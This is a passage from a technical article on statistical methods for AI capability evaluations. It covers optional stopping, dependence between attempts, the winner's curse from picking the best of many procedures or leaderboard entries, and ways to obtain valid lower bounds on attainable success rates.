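The estimator above only works for k up to n. To predict pass@k for larger k, Schaeffer and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the distribution of success rates across tasks and calculate pass@k from the curve. In their tests on artificial data, this method predicted how fast scores improve with errors about ten times smaller than those from extending the pass@k trend directly. But the prediction depends on the shape of the curve at success rates too low to measure. If a model has failed all 100 attempts at a task, its true success rate might be one in 1,000 or one in a million. Pass@10,000 would be close to 100% in the first case and about 1%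 in the second. Such predictions may help evaluators plan, but evaluators shouldn't present them as lower bounds.

### Deciding when to stop

So far we have assumed that evaluators fix the number of attempts in advance. In practice, they may keep going until the model succeeds, or stop early because the results look clear. This is called optional stopping, and whether it matters depends on the stopping rule and on what they report.

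Suppose a model fails 19 times and then succeeds. The exact lower limit is 0.26% whether the evaluators planned 20 attempts or planned to stop at the first success, because the chance of succeeding by the 20th attempt is the same as the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. Stopping after any other fixed number of successes also gives the same lower limit as planning the number of attempts in advance.

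This stopping rule biases the raw success rate upward. If the true rate is 5% and evaluators always stop at the first success, the rates they report will average about 16%, because they sometimes succeed on the first or second attempt and record a rate of 100% or 50%. The exact limit accounts for these early successes, but evaluators must count every failure before the success, including attempts they thought of as practice.

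Stopping when the running success rate looks good is worse. A model with a true rate of 20% has a 40% chance of reaching a running rate of at least 50% at some point. Computing the exact limit after every attempt and stopping when it looks high enough doesn't solve the problem. With a true rate of 20% and up to 20 attempts, the limit will exceed 20% at some point about 11% of the time, compared with 3% if evaluators check it only once, after the 20th attempt. With no cap on the number of attempts, the limit is certain to exceed 20% eventually.

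Evaluators who want to be free to stop at any time need a confidence sequence. It gives a lower limit after every attempt, with at most a 5% chance that any of these limits ever exceeds the true rate.

Evaluators can construct a confidence sequence by imagining a gambler who starts with £1 and bets on each attempt at odds that would be fair if the success rate were some candidate value, say 20%. If the rate is 20%, he can't expect to make money with any strategy, and the chance that his fortune ever reaches £20 is at most one in 20. So if his fortune does reach £20, the evaluators can reject that candidate value. They do the same for every other candidate value, and the lower limit is the lowest value they have not rejected.

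Suppose the gambler begins by treating all success rates as equally likely and updates his view after each attempt. After x successes in n attempts, his fortune in pounds against a candidate rate p is

1 / [(n + 1) C(n, x) pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ]

Three successes in ten attempts then give a lower limit of 3.7%, compared with 8.7% when the number of attempts is fixed in advance. Six in ten give 19%, compared with 30%. Other betting strategies give somewhat different limits, but for a small experiment it is usually better to fix the number of attempts in advance and stick to it.

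Evaluators should also decide beforehand how to score runs interrupted by technical faults. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which made 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, counts connection errors and other system faults as failures. This may understate what the model can do, but it prevents evaluators from discarding a run because its result was disappointing.

### When attempts are not independent

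The exact limit also assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that, given the model's true success rate, the result of one attempt doesn't help predict the next. The clearest violation is running the model ten times with the same random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. If all ten runs are identical, ten successes in ten attempts count as only one success in one attempt, and the lower limit falls from 74% to 5%.

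The results of repeated attempts can also be partly correlated. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that evaluators may not notice when a provider serves a degraded version of a model, for instance because of a software fault. Runs on a day when this happens may all do worse than runs on other days. If attempts come in batches of m, and any two results in the same batch have a correlation of r, then n attempts carry about as much information as n / [1 + (m − 1)r] independent ones. With batches of ten and a correlation of 0.3, 100 attempts carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. Evaluators can reduce the problem by spreading their attempts over more batches.

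An agent may also change the conditions for later attempts by leaving behind a file with part of the solution or using up a resource. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the estimators for pass@k and pass^k are valid when earlier attempts leave the environment unchanged, so evaluators should reset it before each attempt.

If a model writes one program and it passes 18 of 20 tests, the model has made one attempt, not 20. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), which is not the paper by Dragoi and colleagues, calls it a "category error" to use the number of tests as the number of attempts in the pass@k formula.

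Even independent runs of one task cannot replace new tasks, as Wang's variance formula implies. Suppose a model guesses the answer to a four-option question and makes the same guess every time. It has a one-in-four chance of being right in all ten attempts. If it is, evaluators will correctly conclude that it reliably answers this question. They would be wrong to conclude that it understands the subject, and more runs would not reveal the mistake. If a model succeeds in 100 of 100 runs on one task, the lower limit on its success rate for that task is 97%. If that task was drawn at random from a wider group, the lower limit on the average success rate for the group is only 5%.

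One set of AISI's tasks includes six that would take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in every run on all six, with a cap on the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). If these six were a random sample of tasks this long, the lower limit on the model's average success rate across all such tasks would be 61%, however many times AISI had run each one. AISI acknowledges that a larger sample might include long tasks that are harder or easier for models.

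AISI calculates the uncertainty in its broader results by resampling both the tasks and the runs 1,000 times and measuring how much the estimate varies. Resampling cannot produce failures that the original data lacks, so every resample of those six tasks alone would have a perfect score. The exact limit is therefore more informative for those tasks.

When evaluators compare two models, the models can also differ clearly on a fixed set of questions but not on the wider group, as Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. In NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work by the US standards agency, a group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about tables of data and the other about logical arguments. Compared with the logic questions, the models answered any one table question more consistently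 from run to run, but their success varied more between questions. An evaluator with a limited budget would therefore gain relatively more from adding new questions to the table set and from repeating the existing questions in the logic set.

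## How taking the best score overstates performance

The exact limit works for a procedure that evaluators chose before seeing any results, but it can fail badly when they try several and report the highest score. On average, the highest score is above the true success rate of the procedure that produced it, an effect called selection bias or the winner's curse.

### Twenty equally good procedures

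Suppose evaluators try 20 procedures, each with a true success rate of 30%, and run each one once on its own random sample of 50 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points. Each score will average 30%, but the highest of the 20 will average about 42%. There is an 83% chance that at least one procedure will score 40% or more.

Reporting the exact lower limit for the best-scoring procedure doesn't solve the problem. A procedure that solves 21 of its 50 tasks has a limit just above the true rate of 30%, so the limit is wrong whenever the best-scoring procedure solves 21 or more. A single procedure does this 4.8% of the time, within the 5% that the rule allows, but at least one of the 20 does it 62% of the time.

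When all the procedures are equally good, the winner is just the one with the most luck. If K procedures have a true rate of p and each has its own n tasks, then

expected overstatement ≈ κ × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here κ is the average highest value among K random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. A common shortcut replaces κ with √(2 ln K), but Hu and Tang point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) that this is accurate only for large K. With 20 procedures, the shortcut would give an overstatement of 16 points instead of 12.

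The table gives the expected best score when every procedure has a true rate of 30%.

| Procedures tried | 50 tasks each | 200 tasks each | 1,000 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 34% | 32% | 31% |
| 20 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| 100 | 47% | 38% | 34% |

The bias grows quickly over the first few procedures and slowly after that. Using more tasks reduces it, but halving it takes four times as many.

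Evaluators usually run all their procedures on the same tasks, which also makes the bias smaller. If the tasks happen to be easy, every score goes up, so only luck that differs between procedures affects which one scores best. If every pair of scores has a correlation of r, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − r). In the earlier example of a model with a 30% success rate, the variances were 0.10 for data and 0.11 for prediction. If the same tasks are hard for all 20 procedures, r is about 0.48, and the expected best score falls from 42% to about 39%. An easy set of tasks can still make all 20 scores too high as estimates for the wider population of tasks, but trying more procedures doesn't increase this error.

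The bias nearly disappears if one procedure is much better than the rest. If one of the 20 had a true rate of 60% and the others stayed at 30%, it would get the best score about 99% of the time, and that score would average close to 60%.

Smaller differences between the procedures' true rates reduce the overstatement less than one might expect. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the same problem in decision analysis, where someone estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. With three equally good options, the winning estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to that paper gives an overstatement of 0.54 standard errors when the options' true values are one standard error apart, 0.21 when they are two apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because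 of a mistake in the simulation. With 50 tasks, three procedures whose true rates are about 6.5 points (one standard error) apart would therefore produce a winning score about 3.5 points too high on average.

### Which true rate does the best score overstate?

People can mean at least three things by the "true" figure behind a best score:

- the winner's rate, which is the true success rate of the procedure that scored highest;
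- the highest rate tried, which may belong to a procedure that lost;
- the task-by-task rate, which evaluators would reach if they knew which procedure was best for each task and always used it.

In the earlier invented example with three procedures, the best score of 44% was 14 percentage points above the underlying rate of the procedure that produced it and 8 points above the highest underlying rate among the three.

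The gap between these two rates can be large when procedures differ and the data are noisy. Suppose the true rates of 20 procedures vary around an average of 30% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and evaluators again test each procedure on its own 50 tasks. The best score will average about 45% and the highest true rate about 39%, but the true rate of the procedure with the best score will average only about 36%. The evaluators will therefore overstate the performance of the procedure they keep, and they will often discard a better one.

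The best score also overstates, on average, the highest true rate among the procedures tried. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) gives a short proof: the procedure with the highest true rate has a score that equals that rate on average, and the top score is never lower than that procedure's score, so on average the top score is at least as high as the highest true rate. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) reports that no unbiased estimator of the highest true average exists in general. The usual alternative is cross-validation, which uses some of the data to choose the winner and the rest to score it, but the paper reports that this can also have a large bias.

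If all the procedures are within the effort budget, a valid lower limit on either of these two rates is also a valid lower limit on the attainable success rate, A. The winner's rate is often more useful because evaluators know which procedure it belongs to and can test that procedure again. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the winner's rate from the average performance that someone would get by rerunning the whole search and using whatever it returned.

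The task-by-task rate can be higher than A, and it is also much harder to estimate. In the earlier example, 20 procedures each had a true rate of 30%. If each has that rate on every task, choosing between them doesn't help, and the task-by-task rate is also 30%. But evaluators who run each procedure once per task will see at least one success on 99.9% of tasks. If they run each procedure ten times per task and take the highest success rate on each task, the average of those rates will still be 58%.

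Evaluators can reduce this bias only by running more attempts per task. Adding more tasks doesn't help, because the evaluators make a new selection on every task and each selection overstates performance, so the errors don't cancel out.

### Choosing the best model for each question

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, estimated a task-by-task rate for a group of models instead of a group of procedures. They ran 21 language models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks, which cover coding, reasoning, medicine and other subjects. Fowler, Smith and most of their co-authors work at Martian, which sells model routing, a service that sends each request to the model that seems best suited to it. Martian therefore has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of model makes a big difference. However, they correct for a bias that would have made Martian's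 product look better, and which they say earlier studies of routing ignored.

The simple method, which takes the highest observed success rate on each question, inflated accuracy by up to 8.7%. This seems to be a relative figure, since the largest gap in the reported results is 4.5 percentage points, on the coding benchmark BigCodeBench (53.6% before correction and 49.1% after). The correction lowered average accuracy across all 16 benchmarks only from 89.4% to 88.8%.

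That is much less than the 28 points in the example with ten attempts per task. One reason is that the models usually either succeeded or failed on most of their attempts at a given question, so luck had less effect on which model was chosen. Scores on many of the benchmarks were also so close to 100% that they couldn't rise much further. The bias in cost was larger. Choosing whichever model happened to look cheap made routing appear 37.5% less expensive than it was, on average.

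If the models' results are independent, theory predicts that the bias will fall with the square root of the number of attempts per question, so quadrupling the attempts halves it. When Fowler and colleagues simulated models with correlated results, the rate of decline varied, and at the slowest rate, halving the bias would take 16 times as many attempts. They also found that the decline became regular only after about 50 attempts per question, whereas they had only ten.

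Fowler and colleagues used two corrections. The first calculates the inflated estimate for different numbers of attempts, fits a curve to the results and extends it to estimate the value with unlimited attempts. Ten attempts were too few for the simple formula, so they fitted a more flexible curve, and they acknowledge that extending it is risky. The second is a statistical model in which each question has a topic and a difficulty, and each language model has an aptitude for each topic. It estimates every success probability from all the results together, so one lucky run counts for less. They call some of the statistical model's structure ad hoc. They tested both methods on artificial data with known answers and compared them with each other. These checks are reassuring but don't show that either method is accurate on real benchmarks.

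The paper's title says that benchmarks "miss 82% of model performance", but this claim is much weaker than the paper's correction for luck. After that correction, Fowler and colleagues estimate that always choosing the best model for each question would remove 54% of the best single model's errors. To reach 82%, they ask all 21 models each question ten times and count it as solved if any of the 210 answers is right. They say this assumes a free judge that always recognises a correct answer. They describe their comparisons as matched in cost, but in their own results this method costs about 55 times as much as the best single model, even without paying for a judge.

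The method also counts lucky guesses as successes, as pass@k does. If 21 models each made one random guess at a four-option question, at least one would be right 99.8% of the time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, the 21 models reach a combined score of 100% with one answer each, meaning at least one model answers each question correctly. The best single model scores 94.0%, so most of the combined score clearly reflects knowledge, but the last six points could easily come from guessing.

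Finally, the 82% is an average of percentage reductions, so a benchmark where accuracy rises from 97.4% to 100% counts as a 100% reduction in errors. The average error rate falls by 73%, from 17.6% to 4.8%. On coding tasks, a user with good tests might get some of this gain in practice. But the gain comes from combining 21 models with a perfect judge, so it isn't evidence that any one model's score understates its ability.

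### Pulling extreme scores towards the average

Shrinkage, a standard correction for selection bias, moves scores toward the average based on how much of the variation between them comes from luck rather than real differences. In the example where true rates had a standard deviation of 5 points, the variance was 25 from real differences and 42 from luck. Real differences therefore made up 25 / (25 + 42), or 37%, of the total variance, so on average only 37% of the winner's lead over the average score was real. If the winner scores 45% and the average score is 30%, the shrunken estimate is 30 + 0.37 × 15, or about 36%, which matches the winner's average true rate.

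Evaluators can estimate these variances by measuring how much the scores vary and subtracting the variation they would expect from luck alone. The blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, a method of this kind. Like the pass@k estimator, a shrunken score is meant to be right on average and is not a lower limit.

Hu and Tang tested shrinkage on language models that improve their own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, a model saw a few of its mistakes and wrote up to four new versions of its instructions. The program scored them on the same small set of selection items every round and, in the simplest design, kept the best version if it beat the current one. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 separate items to compare each run's reported gain with its real one.

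The table shows the results after 19 rounds, in percentage points. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which includes both the average bias and random misses in either direction.

| Selection items | Average true gain | Average overstatement | After shrinkage | Typical error | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 0.7 | 15.5 | 10.7 |
| 64 | 9.6 | 6.1 | −0.7 | 9.0 | 7.6 |
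| 256 | 14.2 | 1.8 | −1.4 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

With 16 items, the loops reported an average gain of about 17 points when the real gain was about 6. Shrinkage removed nearly all of this bias on average, but much less of the error in individual runs. With 256 items, it made the estimates slightly worse. (The true gains in the different rows aren't directly comparable, since the 256-item row covers fewer kinds of run.)

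At 16 items, shrinkage worked well on average, but it left biases ranging from −8.5 to +5.8 points within particular combinations of model and task. On one task, sorting questions by the type of answer they ask for, the first rewrites produced large real improvements and shrinkage removed too much. On two others it removed too little. Hu and Tang attribute this to reusing the same items. The current instructions have won partly by luck on those items, and this luck affects every later comparison, so it doesn't show up in the spread of scores within one round. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh items removed the bias and reduced the typical error at 16 selection items to 5.7 points.

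Keeping a change only if it scores better can bias the result even when there is just one candidate. Suppose a new prompt is really 5 points worse than the old one, and the measured difference has a standard error of 5 points. The new prompt will look better about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured difference will be about 7.6 points too favourable on average, so evaluators will record a small improvement when the change made performance worse.

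Hu and Tang also found large overstatements in GEPA, an existing program that searches for better prompts and picks the one that scores highest on a validation set. With 16 validation items, its scores implied a gain of 18.8 points at sorting bank customers' messages, but the real gain was 1.2. On school mathematics problems, the scores implied a gain of 6.2 points for a prompt that was actually 0.9 points worse. These are the scores GEPA uses to choose prompts. Its developers' published results come from separate test sets.

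Larger selection sets aren't always the best use of an evaluator's budget. They led to better instructions on the question-sorting task in Hu and Tang's main experiment, but not on the mathematics problems. They didn't detectably improve GEPA's final prompts either, since small sets let it try many more candidates. Evaluators may still be able to reduce the bias without getting a worse result. In the example with varying true rates, testing 20 procedures on 50 tasks each takes 1,000 attempts. Testing 10 procedures on 100 tasks each would take the same number of attempts and find a winner with about the same true rate, 36%, but its score would be about 5 points too high instead of 10.

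### Leaderboards

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the winner's curse on public leaderboards. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix 500 real software problems. Their snapshot had 173 entries, each combining a model with a scaffold. Three of the top seven used versions of Claude 4.5 Opus with different scaffolds, and scored 79.2%, 79.2% and 76.8%. Taking the highest of these scores as a lower bound on what the model can do is the inference discussed here.

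Xu and colleagues estimate the correction by repeating the selection on samples of the existing results. They draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, with repeats allowed, rank all the entries on this smaller set, and measure how far the winner's score exceeds its score on the full set. They do this 5,000 times, average the differences, and scale the result down because a smaller set of tasks is noisier. Drawing fewer than 500 tasks matters when the leaders are nearly tied, because the standard version of this method can fail in that case.

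For the two leaders on SWE-bench Verified, the correction was 0.9 points, lowering their scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. If all 173 entries had been equally good and each had been tested on separate tasks, the formula for equal procedures would have given an overstatement of about 5 points. The correction was smaller because many entries were clearly worse and all of them shared the same tasks. But 0.9 points still matters for claims of a new record, because the top score rose 13 times in 2025 and seven of those rises were smaller than that. Xu and colleagues could not clearly separate the top 13 entries.

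Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and it was over one point on seven of them. The two largest corrections were on benchmarks with only 50 tasks. On one of these, the correction was 3.1 points even though the benchmark had only seven entries. Large corrections are therefore a risk for evaluators who can run only a few long tasks, like the six in AISI's set.

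To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, chose the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. Over 200 splits per benchmark, the winner's score on the first half was too high by an average of 2.38 points. The correction reduced this error to 0.73 points. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true rates, it reduced the average overstatement from 1.41 to 0.21 points.

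These corrections account only for chance in which tasks the benchmark includes. Xu and colleagues used one fixed set of answers from each entry, so they did not measure how much the scores would change if the models ran again. They also did not correct for models that had seen the tasks in training or for developers who adjusted their systems after seeing earlier results.

Their method also can't account for entries that nobody published. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this problem on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. In a simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one this way because its developer submitted several versions and the stronger family's developer submitted one.

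Evaluators can do the same thing without meaning to. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) warn in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that too much optimisation on a validation set may inflate apparent performance. If evaluators reword a prompt 30 times, check the score each time and report only the last version, they have tried 30 procedures, even if they think of it as one, and anyone correcting the result needs to know about all 30.

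## Making the best result a valid lower bound

Evaluators can get a valid lower bound on the attainable success rate, A, from a search by collecting new data or by correcting the exact limit for the number of procedures they tried. They can also get a higher limit from the same data by making assumptions about how the procedures relate to each other. All of these methods account only for luck and assume that the scorer makes no mistakes.

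### Choosing on one set of tasks and testing on another

The simplest method keeps the search separate from the final measurement:

1. Divide the tasks at random into a tuning set and a final set.
2. Try any number of procedures on the tuning set and choose one.
3. Run that procedure once on each task in the final set.
4. Report the exact lower limit for the final result alone.

The evaluators run only one procedure on the final set, so the exact limit applies to it, and the luck that helped it win on the tuning set doesn't affect its final score. If they chose the wrong procedure, the limit will be lower than it could have been but still valid.

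The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends splitting the test items into three sets that don't overlap. Evaluators experiment by hand on two to five items, tune on 70–80% of the items, and keep 20–30% for the final evaluation. They should not look at the final set while tuning. The Network calls tuning on the data used for the reported results "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It also asks evaluators to record which settings they tried and which they discarded.

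The guidance refers evaluators to the AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol for more detail on the split. In its summary of the protocol, the Institute tells researchers to establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study and avoid data leakage, which happens when information about the final tasks reaches the search. Its researchers also share negative results with each other.

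The Network's guidance does not cover agent evaluations, though it says many of its practices apply to them too. Agent evaluations often have few tasks, and a small final set gives a weak bound. The table shows the lower limit when the chosen procedure solves 40% of the final tasks.

| Final tasks | Solved | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 15% |
| 15 | 6 | 19% |
| 50 | 20 | 28% |
| 200 | 80 | 34% |

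With 50 tasks, the recommended percentages would leave only 10 to 15 for the final test. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets usually matters more.

Evaluators can sometimes get a higher lower bound by using more tasks for the final test than for tuning. Suppose they have 200 tasks and 20 procedures, whose true success rates vary around 30% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each procedure's luck is independent of the others'. If they tune on 150 tasks, the procedure they choose will have an average true rate of about 37.5%, and the 50 final tasks will typically give a lower limit of about 26%. If they tune on only 50 tasks, the average true rate falls to about 36%, but the 150 final tasks will typically give a lower limit of about 29%. Tuning on fewer tasks also reduces the total number of attempts from 3,050 to 1,150.

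The method fails if evaluators use the final set more than once without correcting for it. If they return to tuning after a disappointing result and then test another procedure on the same tasks, they are selecting again. They can allow for this by planning two final tests from the start and computing each limit at 97.5% confidence instead of 95%.

If a benchmark contains several versions of one puzzle, evaluators should also keep them all on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a procedure that happens to suit that puzzle will do well on both sets, and the lower bound may be too high for other tasks of the same general kind.

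### A stricter limit for every procedure

Evaluators who can't spare any tasks for a final test can use all their data for the search and correct for the number of procedures. If they tried K procedures and accept a total error probability of α, they compute an exact lower limit for each procedure at error level α/K and report the highest. With 20 procedures and a total error of 5%, each limit has an error level of 0.25%.

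The proof that this bounds A takes three lines:

1. No procedure's true rate is above A, so if the highest limit is above A, it is also above the true rate of its own procedure.
2. Each limit has a probability of at most α/K of being above its own procedure's true rate.
3. The probability that this happens to at least one of the K limits is therefore at most K × α/K = α.

The third line is true whether or not the results are independent, so evaluators can test all the procedures on the same tasks. Without the correction, the probability that at least one of 20 independent 95% lower limits is too high can be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

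The corrected lower bound falls slowly as the number of procedures grows. If the best procedure solves 21 of 50 tasks, the bound is 30% if it was the only one tried, 23% if it was one of 20, 21% if one of 100, and 18% if one of 1,000.

The procedure with the highest score doesn't always have the highest limit. Among 20 procedures, one that solved 70 of 200 tasks (35%) would have a limit of about 26%, higher than the 23% for one that solved 21 of 50 (42%).

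Evaluators can also divide the 5% unequally, as long as they do so before seeing any results. If they expect one of the 20 procedures to do best, they might give it an error level of 2.5% and split the other 2.5% equally among the remaining 19. Solving 21 of 50 tasks would then give the favoured procedure a lower limit of 28%. The same score would give any other procedure a lower limit of 22%, only a point lower than with equal shares.

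This method works only if K counts every procedure the evaluators tried, including those they soon gave up on. The correction can also be larger than necessary. If 20 rewordings of one prompt succeed and fail on almost exactly the same tasks, the best of them is only slightly more likely to get a high score by luck than a single prompt would be, but the method still corrects for 20 procedures.

### Evidence from all the procedures together

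The corrected limit ignores everything except the result of one procedure. Evaluators can sometimes do better by using all the results.

One way is to average the procedures' results. The average true rate of several procedures can't be higher than that of the best one, so a lower limit on the average is also a lower limit on A. This holds even though the average estimates typical performance rather than the best the model can do. Suppose 20 procedures, each tested on its own 50 tasks, solve 300 of the 1,000 tasks in total. The exact lower limit on the average is then 27.6%. If the best procedure scored 42%, its corrected lower limit would be only 23%.

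Pooling works well here because the procedures have similar true rates. If one procedure had a true rate of 60% and the other 19 had rates of 30%, the average would be 31.5%, and a lower bound on that average would be far below the best procedure's 60%.

The gain also depends on using different tasks for each procedure. If all 20 procedures run on the same 50 tasks, and results on the same task correlate at 0.48, as in the earlier example, the 1,000 attempts provide about as much information as 100 independent ones. The lower limit for the wider population of tasks falls to about 22%.

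Evaluators can also test the hypothesis that no procedure's true rate is above some threshold, such as 25%. If they reject it, at least one procedure's true rate is above the threshold, so A is too.

For each procedure, the evaluators compute a p-value, the probability of a score at least as high as the one observed if the procedure's true rate were exactly 25%. They can then reject the hypothesis if the smallest p-value is no larger than α/K. This test is equivalent to the corrected limit, since the highest threshold they can reject this way is the limit they would have reported.

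Fisher's method combines all the p-values by adding up their natural logarithms and multiplying the total by −2. For 20 procedures with independent results, this figure will exceed 55.8 at most 5% of the time if no procedure is above the threshold.

The two tests can disagree in either direction. If all 20 procedures each solve 17 of their 50 tasks, every p-value is 0.098, far above the 0.0025 needed to reject the hypothesis using the smallest one. But Fisher's figure is 93, which is easily high enough to reject it. Many modest successes can together be strong evidence that at least one procedure is above 25%, even though they don't show which one. If instead one procedure has a p-value of 0.001 and the other 19 have p-values of 0.5, the smallest p-value is enough to reject the hypothesis, but Fisher's figure is only 40, which is too low to reject it.

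Fisher's method can reject true hypotheses far too often when the procedures' chance errors are positively correlated. In the extreme case where all 20 procedures always get the same result, it counts the same evidence 20 times and can reject a true hypothesis about 25% of the time instead of 5%.

E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is the final fortune of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the true rate is above the threshold, like the gambler used earlier to build a confidence sequence. Suppose the threshold is 20% and he bets as if the rate were 40%. His money doubles after every success and shrinks to three-quarters after every failure. If the procedure solves 21 of 50 tasks, he ends with about £499, far more than the £20 needed to reject a true rate of 20% or less.

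With 20 procedures, evaluators can run 20 of these bets and average the final fortunes. The £20 rule also applies to the average, even if the procedures share tasks. If one bet ends with £499 and the other 19 end with almost nothing, the average is about £25, so evaluators can conclude that A is above 20%.

Evaluators can also multiply e-values if they test procedures one after another on fresh tasks. The gambler carries his winnings from one test to the next, so if he multiplies his money by four on the first procedure and by six on the second, he turns £1 into £24, though neither result would have been enough alone. The evaluators can design the second procedure after seeing how the first one did. But they have to choose each bet before seeing the results that determine its payout, and a poorly chosen bet can waste good evidence.

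### What hierarchical models assume

The shrinkage formula described earlier gives a single corrected estimate. A full hierarchical model also gives a range of plausible true rates for each procedure. It assumes that the true rates all come from one distribution, estimates the average and spread of that distribution from all the scores, and combines it with each procedure's own result. Evaluators can then report the value that a procedure's true rate has a 95% probability of exceeding under the hierarchical model.

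Suppose the procedures' true success rates average 30% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If we use a beta distribution, a standard choice, this prior information is equivalent to 24.9 successes in 83 attempts. If the best-scoring procedure then solves 21 of 50 tasks, the combined total is 45.9 successes in 133 attempts, which gives an estimated true rate of 34.5% and a 95% lower limit of 27.9%.

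The model needs no further correction for selection. If the assumed distribution is right, the limit is as trustworthy for the selected procedure as for one picked at random. This guarantee is weaker than that of the α/K method, which holds whatever the true rates are.

The limit can depend heavily on the prior. If the true rates averaged 20% instead of 30%, the same 21 successes would give a limit of 22.9%. The assumed spread matters less in this example, where the limit is 27.9% with a standard deviation of 2 points and 29.2% with a standard deviation of 10 points.

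Assuming that the distribution of true rates has a single peak can also be a mistake. Suppose ten of twenty procedures are badly designed and have true rates of 10%, while the other ten have true rates of 35%. If each is tested on 50 tasks, the best score will average about 45%. A model with one broad peak can only fit the large spread by making very good procedures common, so it will reduce this score only to about 42%. The winner's true rate is 35%, so most of the overstatement remains.

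The opposite mistake is safer. If 19 of the procedures are versions of one prompt and the 20th is a much better scaffold, the model will pull the scaffold's score too far towards the prompts' scores. The limit will then be lower than necessary but is unlikely to be above A.

Some hierarchical models use no data from other procedures or systems. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) estimated the abilities of each of 68 agents from that agent's own results on 69 tasks in a simulated 3D environment. The agents had to find a reward, and the model used the reward's size, distance and position to work out how much navigation and visual ability each task required.

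Burden and colleagues started with priors that assumed very little about these abilities, but they made stronger assumptions about the tasks. For instance, their model multiplies an agent's expected performance in navigation by its expected performance in vision, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. An evaluator who used such a model to set a lower bound would need to defend its equations instead of an assumption about how similar the procedures are.

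### Searches that learn from earlier scores

So far, the α/K method has assumed that evaluators listed their procedures before seeing any results. In practice, they often look at why one procedure failed and design the next one to fix the problem. If they keep using the same tasks, the second line of the proof no longer holds, because the later procedures were designed to suit those tasks.

A final test on fresh tasks is still valid no matter how the evaluators found the winning procedure. The α/K method also works if they set a maximum number of procedures in advance and test each new one on fresh tasks.

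If evaluators reuse the tasks, K has to include every procedure they might have designed if the earlier results had been different. K is larger when they learn more from each test. Suppose they try 20 procedures in turn on the same 50 tasks, follow a fixed rule for designing the next one, and learn only whether each one beat the best so far. They could then have tried about a million different procedures. If the best one solves 21 tasks, the corrected lower limit is about 12%.

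If they see every score instead, each test has 51 possible results, the number of possible procedures has 33 digits, and the limit falls to about 0.5%. These are worst cases, since most of the possible procedures would be nearly identical, but they show how quickly detailed feedback can use up a set of tasks.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies this problem for public benchmarks. Earlier research had been fairly reassuring. On new test data for image-recognition benchmarks, absolute accuracy shifted but relative progress mostly remained, and an analysis of over 100 machine-learning competitions found little severe overfitting.

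One explanation comes from a method called the Ladder, which reveals a new score only if it clearly beats the previous record, so most submissions reveal very little about the test set. Developers who respond only to convincing improvements may get much the same protection without using the method.

Allouah and Duchi argue that this protection can fail when a benchmark has several criteria and users can choose how to weight them. A model that sets no record under one weighting may set one under another, so many more submissions reveal information. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set needed to track the best score among k submissions grows in proportion to log k. But if the number of criteria also grows with log k, the required size can grow in proportion to √k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 would then require a test set ten times as large instead of twice as large. This worst-case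 result holds even if the benchmark reveals only which model is approximately the best.

They also attacked four language-model benchmarks. Their program generated random rules for choosing which of two models should answer each question. It submitted thousands of the resulting combinations and used the feedback to choose which rules to keep. The final system then picked a model for each question by a vote among those rules.

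The final system never came first on the held-out questions. It came first on the reused questions in 95% of trials when the benchmark gave results by task for each submission, unless an earlier one had done at least as well on every task. When the benchmark revealed only new records for the overall score, it came first on the reused questions in 49% of trials.

Allouah and Duchi acknowledge that the attack was deliberate and leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. But evaluators who read transcripts of failed attempts get much more detailed feedback than either version of the attack used, so they should probably assume that their tuning tasks can no longer support a lower bound.

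SIREN, a method developed by Zhang and colleagues, begins once such a search is over:

1. Fix a shortlist of procedures from the search.
2. Run all of them on a separate pool of tasks.
3. Split the pool at random into two halves. Use the scores on one half to give each procedure a weight, with higher scores getting more weight, and take the weighted average of the scores on the other half.
4. Repeat this for ten random splits and average the results.
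5. Estimate the uncertainty by randomly changing how much each task counts, 2,000 times.

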